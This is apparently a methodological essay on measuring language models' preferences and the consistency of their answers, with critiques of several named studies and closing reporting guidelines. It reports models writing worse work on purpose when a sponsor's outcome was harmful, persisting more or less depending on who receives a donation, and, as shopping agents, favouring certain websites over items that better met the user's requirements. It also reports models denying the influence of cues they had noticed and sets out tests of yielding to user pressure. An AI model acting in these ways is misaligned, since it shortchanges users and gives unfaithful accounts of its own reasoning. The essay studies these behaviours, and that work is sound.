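The models' choice rates were therefore highly repeatable but easy to change. In an extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time. A sentence naming the group that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed that rate to 2% or 95%, depending on the group. The entropy fell from almost 1 bit to 0.14 or 0.29 bits, respectively.

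Testing both directions also helps interpret even splits. In about 40% of the cases where the models had no detectable lean on the first two sets of questions, a cue moved them further one way than the other. An indifferent model should respond about equally to equally strong cues in either direction, so the models may have had an undetected lean in some of these cases. The unequal responses may also have occurred because the cue was more believable in one direction.

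Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect, accounting for 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts on whom to save and 10.5% of those on stereotypes. Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the answers from these cases, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Such a denial can be true of a particular answer, since many answers would be the same without a cue that lowers a choice rate from 60% to 45%. Even so, asking a model what influenced it can't replace comparing its choice rates with and without the cue.

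If an assistant makes the same choice whichever answer the cues favor, that choice is at least stronger than the cues. A choice that changes with the cues is harder to interpret, because the assistant may give weight to the people in the question but more weight to what its user wants.

### Disagreement from the user

A researcher can also test whether the model keeps its answer when a user objects. The researcher asks about the library and the pool in a new conversation, replies to the answer with "I disagree, I think it should be the other one", and asks for a final choice. The objection contains no argument, so it gives the model no new information about the buildings.

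The test needs a comparison group in which the second message only asks the model to choose again. A model with an 80/20 split whose second answer was independent of its first would give a different answer 32% of the time without any pressure. Only changes beyond the comparison group's rate count as an effect of pressure. The researcher should also report library and pool answers separately. If the model switches away from the pool at once but keeps choosing the library, it leans toward the library, which the overall rate would hide.

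A model might also hold firm only because it tends to repeat its last answer. The researcher can check by writing a conversation in which the model appears to have chosen the pool. If it sticks with the pool as firmly as it did with the library, its firmness comes from the conversation rather than from a preference between the buildings. A third group of conversations should include a good reason to switch, such as news that the town already has two libraries. The results best fit a stable preference if the model keeps its own answer under bare disagreement, switches when given the good reason, and drops the planted answer.

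Blandfort and colleagues' study includes a similar but milder test, in which the user states a preference before the model chooses. When the models reasoned first, the effect of this cue weakened, but the effect of example choices became much stronger. Resistance to a user's opinion therefore doesn't imply resistance to other irrelevant parts of a prompt.

### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good work

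All of these tests still ask the model to choose or defend an answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) instead tests whether fitted utilities affect how well a model performs an unrelated task.

The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four areas they tested involved saving the lives of some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth was political policies. They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders at temperature 0 and held back 5% of the pairs from the fitting. On the held-back pairs, the fitted utilities predicted the model's choice 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and area.

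Some of those predictions were easy, because saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which don't involve counts like these, so the preferences were coherent.

The researchers then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each of the 8,400 comparisons paired two entries by the same model, one written when the promised outcome was in the top third of its own ranking and one when it was in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, seeing the pair in both orders and without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

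If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, their entries for those outcomes should have won well over half the time. Excluding ties, they won 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

A result like this could mean that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, or that the models had no room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt.

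| First entry | Second entry | First entry's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake | Dispreferred outcome at stake | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
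| Preferred outcome at stake | Aid for a children's hospital at stake, no effort instruction | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

In the second row, both entries would win the same aid for the children's hospital, and only the effort instruction differed. That difference produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could evidently do better and the judges could see it. In the fourth row, the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the sponsor.

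Essays were also 17 words longer on average with the effort instruction, but only 0.3 words longer with a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one. A larger gap in utility didn't reliably increase the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons, so the 51.2% win rate is based on the other 3,865. The interval allows for a small effect, up to a win rate of 53.6%, but rules out anything close to the effect of asking for more effort. The researchers didn't test the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

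### Why a preference might not improve an essay

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences don't act as incentives, so those that seem misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. One reply is that many real preferences don't act as incentives for writing well. A translator may care a great deal about who wins an election and still translate both parties' leaflets equally well, because she takes pride in her work or because it's her job. Developers train models to do good work for every user, so a model that translated better for sponsors it liked would be failing at what it was trained to do.

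The reply is reasonable, but it isn't enough to defend the stronger claims about fitted utilities. The translator's standards explain her steady work only if she is already doing her best or close to it. The models weren't, since a line of encouragement improved their entries. If a model had saving 1,000 lives as a goal in the sense that people worry about, and a better essay made that more likely, it should have put some of that spare effort into the essay. The models also wrote worse entries when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't keep the same standards regardless of who benefited. This drop in quality may be a trained reaction to harmful requests, which would explain why quality didn't also vary with the models' own rankings.

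The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a model with a coherent ranking pursues the outcomes it ranks highly whenever it can, but only weak evidence against the narrower claim that the ranking describes what the model will favour when it is choosing between the outcomes themselves.

Research on other kinds of behaviour fits the narrower reading better. Zhou and Ackerman describe *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?*, by Slama and colleagues (2026), as the closest study to their own. Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is itself a choice among the outcomes, and so in a way is refusing to help with one of them, whereas solving a problem correctly is not.

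But preferences may sometimes affect how hard a model works as well as what it chooses. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is a form of effort, so this is evidence against a general claim that preferences never act as incentives. A model working through many steps may have more occasions to stop than one writing a single essay, and a weak preference may show only when the model has to decide whether to continue or give up.

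Agents that shop or search for a user give the clearest examples of a preference affecting an action. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that chose things like products and hotels, and found that they favoured items from certain websites. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, the agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the item from the disfavoured site when it was the one that met fewer requirements. Relabelling an item as coming from a favoured site made agents choose it more often. Giving the agents missing information reduced the effect, so the "preference" may be an assumption about quality.

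A model's preferences can also be stronger or weaker in its answers to questions than in its actions. Abels and colleagues compared the weights that models seemed to put on different goals in standard questionnaires with the weights that best explained their moves in strategic games. Every model appeared to care a lot about the environment in the questionnaires, but the weights on the environment and on the other player's payoff were much lower in the games. A company that wants to know how a model will negotiate should therefore measure its choices in negotiations, even if its answers to a questionnaire never vary.

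## Checking published claims of low variability

Three recent studies draw conclusions from how rarely a model's answers change. One established what models believed before making them debate, another tested whom a robot should help first, and a third took repeated answers as a sign that language models have values. All three published enough detail for readers to check what the repeated answers support.

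### Beliefs before a debate

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 questions before having them debate. The questions were 200 dilemmas from MoralChoice, 50 scenarios from research on human judgment, and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

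The prompt told the model to take a clear stance and forbade neutral answers. The team sorted the replies into three categories, one for each stance and one for replies that took neither. Keeping the third category was a good decision because failures to choose then counted as variation. But the ban on neutral answers can make a slight lean look like a firm preference.

The four models ran at their default settings, and the paper doesn't give the temperature. It gives the number of repeats as five in one place and six in another. The published entropies, which are in nats, fit six repeats. For example, the highest value for GPT-4o, 0.4506, is the entropy of a five-to-one split.

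Four such splits among 145 scenarios would give GPT-4o's average entropy of 0.0124 nats, but no whole number of splits among 300 scenarios would. The team therefore seems to have computed the entropies after dropping 155 scenarios on which at least one model changed its stance when the wording of the question changed. The same arithmetic gives the number of scenarios with mixed answers for the other models.

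| Model | Average entropy in bits | Scenarios with mixed answers, out of 145 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.015 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.017 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.018 | 4 |
| o3 | 0.030 | 5 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that all four models are generally consistent under repetition, and the data support this for the 145 scenarios. Six matching replies are weak evidence about any one scenario, because the other answers could still have a combined probability of up to 39%. The scenarios together are much stronger evidence. If GPT-4o had a 90/10 split on every scenario, all six replies would match on only about 77 of them, but they matched on 141. Carro and colleagues also name Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most consistent, but that ranking depends on one or two scenarios and could easily change in a rerun.

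The 145 scenarios are not typical of the original 300. Dropping the others made sense for the debates, which needed models with a settled position, but it also removed many scenarios on which answers would vary if the question were repeated. Suppose a model splits its answers 70/30 under either wording. If the team compared one reply to the new wording with the most common of five earlier replies, the two would differ about 37% of the time. The average entropy over all 300 scenarios would probably have been higher.

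The name of the measure can also mislead readers who know the original into thinking that the low values already account for rewording. The paper calls it marginal action entropy, which is Scherrer and colleagues' name for entropy after averaging over wordings, but calculates it from repeats of a single prompt. The team tested rewording only to decide which scenarios to drop.

That test could miss a habit of answering "no". The paper prints eleven example questions, each with the moral norm the models followed, and in ten of them following the norm means answering "no". One asks whether a judge accepts a bribe, and another whether a personal trainer claims qualifications he doesn't have. A model that answered "no" to everything would have zero entropy, and it would keep its stance under any paraphrase that didn't reverse the question. The models probably weren't doing this, but asking reversed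 questions such as "Do you refuse the bribe?" would have ruled it out. Many of the examples are also easy, so it is unsurprising that the answers don't vary.

In later experiments, the models had to choose which of two listed stances to defend in a debate. They rarely departed from their original stance despite the new format, but did so much more often when the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with it. This doesn't show that they held the original stance weakly, because the prompt also told them to convince that judge.

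The models were also more persuasive when they argued for their original stance, which could mean that the stance affects their behaviour. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a scenario whoever was arguing in about 78–86% of its verdicts, depending on the format. The models may therefore have won because the judge already agreed with them. Carro and colleagues call their method of measuring beliefs "relatively weak".

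### Whom a robot should help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, wrote nine scenarios in which a robot can help only one of two sides. In one, a companion robot has time for one ten-minute session and must choose between a distressed autistic child and a grandparent with dementia. In each scenario, the two sides differ in size, age or status. Ng and Kasneci wanted to know whether models' choices differ between countries in the way people's choices did in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars.

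The study tested four models in four languages, with four versions of the prompt. It covered 576 combinations of conditions, or *cells*. Each cell has 100 replies at temperature 0.7, far more than in most studies of this kind. Every reply had to choose A or B. The published sample code repeats the request if a reply contains no decision, so most refusals would never reach the results.

All 100 replies matched in 302 of the 576 cells, or 52.4%. The rate was 63.9% for GPT-4o and 32.6% for Mistral Large. Ng and Kasneci treat this consistency as a warning sign, because a model that always gives the same answer to a contested question shows no moral uncertainty. They argue that the low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, since the rates differed between models and between types of dilemma at the same temperature.

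This argument shows only that a temperature of 0.7 does not make every model unanimous on every question. Models that favor one answer by different amounts at temperature 1 will also differ in how often they are unanimous at 0.7. The table applies the two-way formula to single-token answers.

| Minority share at temperature 1 | Minority share at 0.7 | Chance that 100 replies match at 1 | Chance that 100 replies match at 0.7 |
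|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 13% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 37% | 87% |

A model that gives the minority answer 2% of the time in every cell at temperature 1 would be unanimous in 13% of cells at that temperature and 68% at 0.7. For a model that gives it 4% of the time, the rates would be 2% and 35%. The rates at 0.7 are close to those for GPT-4o and Mistral Large, respectively. The two hypothetical models differ at 0.7 even though the lower temperature caused most of the unanimity in both.

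Real cells won't be this uniform, and the formula doesn't apply when a model reasons first. It is a fair approximation for the half of the cells where the prompt asked for the decision before the explanation. This probably includes the model the paper calls DeepSeek R1, because its identifier, "deepseek-chat", suggests it was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first by default. In these decision-first cells, 100 matching replies at temperature 0.7 are still compatible with a minority of about 8% at temperature 1. The paper also calls a cell near-deterministic when one answer gets at least 95% of the replies, but a 95/5 split at temperature 0.7 corresponds to about 89/11 at temperature 1.

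The study contains better evidence that temperature isn't the only cause. When the prompt told the model which country it was in, 66.7% of cells were unanimous. Adding an instruction to think step by step before deciding cut that to 27.1% at the same temperature. When the prompt also described how people in that country tend to choose, the rate rose to 56.9%. But only a rerun at temperature 1 would show how many of the 302 cells would remain unanimous.

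The order of the options is another problem. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. Of the unanimous cells, the answer was always B in 64, which a habit of choosing A can't explain, but that habit could have contributed to the other 238. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from A's share in every cell, and report that no two countries changed places. But subtracting the same amount from two numbers never changes which is larger, so the check could not have produced any other result. It also assumes that position has a small and equal effect everywhere. If position was deciding a near-tie, swapping the options could turn 100% for A into 0%. The researchers say they have not yet done a full test with swapped options.

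Even if swapping changed nothing, a unanimous answer in one scenario wouldn't show a general preference. When GPT-4o chose between a chief executive and a homeless patient for a rehabilitation session, it picked the homeless patient every time in 9 of the 16 cells. When it chose between a celebrity and an ordinary traveller for a ticket, it picked the celebrity every time in 14 of 16. The first scenario alone would suggest that GPT-4o favours people of low status, and the second that it favours people of high status. The difference may have a sensible reason, such as the homeless patient having nowhere else to go, but the study can't separate the effect of status from the other details because it has only one scenario for each combination of dilemma and setting.

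The paper's terms for varied answers are also too strong. It classes them as a type of "deliberation behaviour", and its best category describes them as "genuine deliberation", but a model that chose at random would also give varied answers. The study does show that in just over half of the cells, the model gave the same answer nearly every time at temperature 0.7 with the options in that order. That result is useful to a company that plans to run a robot with exactly those settings and prompts.

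### From emoji to values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* combines a small experiment with a very large survey. In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji that goes with a tweet and solve mathematics problems. They asked each question five times in the same words, at temperature 0.2.

Both models nearly always repeated their answers in mathematics, but gave mixed answers to more than half of the emoji questions. The mixed answers are more convincing evidence of variability because the low temperature suppresses minority answers. If a question has two likely single-token answers, and five runs at temperature 0.2 give mixed results half the time, the answers would split about 59/41 at temperature 1. Many of the emoji questions must therefore have been close to ties.

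The same low temperature makes the consistency figures less convincing. At 0.2, the leading answer in that 59/41 split appears 87% of the time, which looks like a strong preference. Five replies also can't show much about the shape of the distribution, because they can produce only seven different entropies, from zero when all match to 2.32 bits when all differ. The paper describes the emoji entropies as having several peaks, but any set of five-reply entropies will tend to cluster at those seven values.

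Zhang and colleagues begin their argument for values with the large gap between how often the models repeated their favourite emoji and how often that emoji was correct. They interpret this gap as *rigidity*, meaning that a model's answers vary but keep returning to the same favourites. They attribute the rigidity to a stable internal orientation, which they call the model's value.

A much simpler explanation is that the models have habits in labelling tweets. For each tweet, the answer key contains the emoji its writer used, but another person might reasonably have picked a different one. A model that puts a red heart on every affectionate tweet would be highly consistent and often wrong, and we could explain this without referring to values. Models also repeat wrong answers to factual questions, presumably because of a false association.

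The mathematics task doesn't help rule this out. A model that is right nearly every time has to be consistent, because there is usually only one right answer. A better comparison would be a difficult factual task with as many possible answers as the emoji task. If the gap were just as large there, subjectivity would not explain it.

The experiment also doesn't test rigidity as the paper defines it, because it only repeats one prompt, and the definition requires a stance to persist across prompts and resist correction. Later results in the paper suggest that many of the measured values are easy to move. The team tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, and prompting alone was enough in 12 of the 20 cases (13 according to another table in the paper). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's preferences are largely impervious to anything done after training.

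The survey is a separate and much stronger study. The team asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, setting each question against 625 backgrounds that varied economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on ten broad values, such as security and achievement, and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people. The models' scores clustered in a small region, mostly away from those of any national population.

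With about 150,000 queries per model, the survey has roughly one query for each combination of question and background. (The paper's stated total of 31.8 million queries is twice what these numbers give.) Unless the researchers also read token probabilities, they can't separate a model's variation under one exact prompt from the effect of changing the background. The emoji experiment has the opposite weakness because it repeats prompts without varying them.

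The paper also reports that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of the least varied country. But this compares how much people differ from one another with how much one model's answers change between prompts, and a single person might vary even less than the models. The claim that the most capable closed models have the most settled values is also doubtful, because by this measure they were less settled than the open models, with an average dispersion of 0.159 compared with 0.110.

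The survey therefore supports the claim that models' answers to value questionnaires differ systematically from people's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires designed for people may miss features of models. Another limitation is that five language models, including GPT-4o, decided which questions counted towards which value. To show that the scores reflect values in a fuller sense, researchers would have to connect them to what the models do outside a questionnaire.

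### What to report and what each claim needs

Most of the doubts about these three studies concern details that take a line or two to report. A study of repeated answers should give:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of collection
- the full prompt, including any instruction not to refuse or stay neutral
- the answer categories, the method of sorting replies into them, and the number of replies discarded or retried
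- the temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort, with actual values instead of "default", and whether the provider applied them
- the number of replies to each exact prompt, and whether each came from a fresh conversation
- every wording and option order, with the answer counts for each
- whether the entropy is fixed-prompt or pooled, and whether it is in bits or nats
- the upper limit on all other answers wherever the replies were unanimous
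- any questions dropped before the calculation, with the results for the full set

The evidence should also match the wording of the conclusion. To support "at least 95% of the time" for six wordings of one question, a study needs 59 replies to each wording, or 354 in total, with no exceptions. Collecting that many is manageable for one important question but difficult for a survey of thousands. Researchers who can't collect enough replies can make one of the weaker claims near the top of the table.

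| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The model gave the same answer every time." | The answer counts, the exact prompt and the settings |
| "The model reliably answers X to this prompt." | Enough independent replies to support a stated rate, at the settings that users will have |
| "Model A is more consistent than model B." | The same questions, categories and number of replies, comparable settings, and a difference larger than chance would produce |
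| "The model consistently prefers X to Y." | Repeated replies to several wordings, with the options in both orders and under different labels, and X as the clear favourite each time |
| "The model strongly prefers X to Y." | A consistent preference at temperatures up to 1, and a trade-off that shows how much of something else it takes to change the choice |
| "The model is indifferent between X and Y." | A nearly even split in both orders, and a clear shift when one option becomes slightly better |
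| "The model believes X." | The same stance when the question reverses "yes" and "no", and answers to related questions that fit it |
| "The model has a stable preference for X." | A consistent preference that fits the model's other choices and predicts its behaviour when nobody asks what it prefers |
| "The model values X." | Choices that favour X in many different situations where it conflicts with other goals, successful predictions of new choices, and matching behaviour outside questionnaires |
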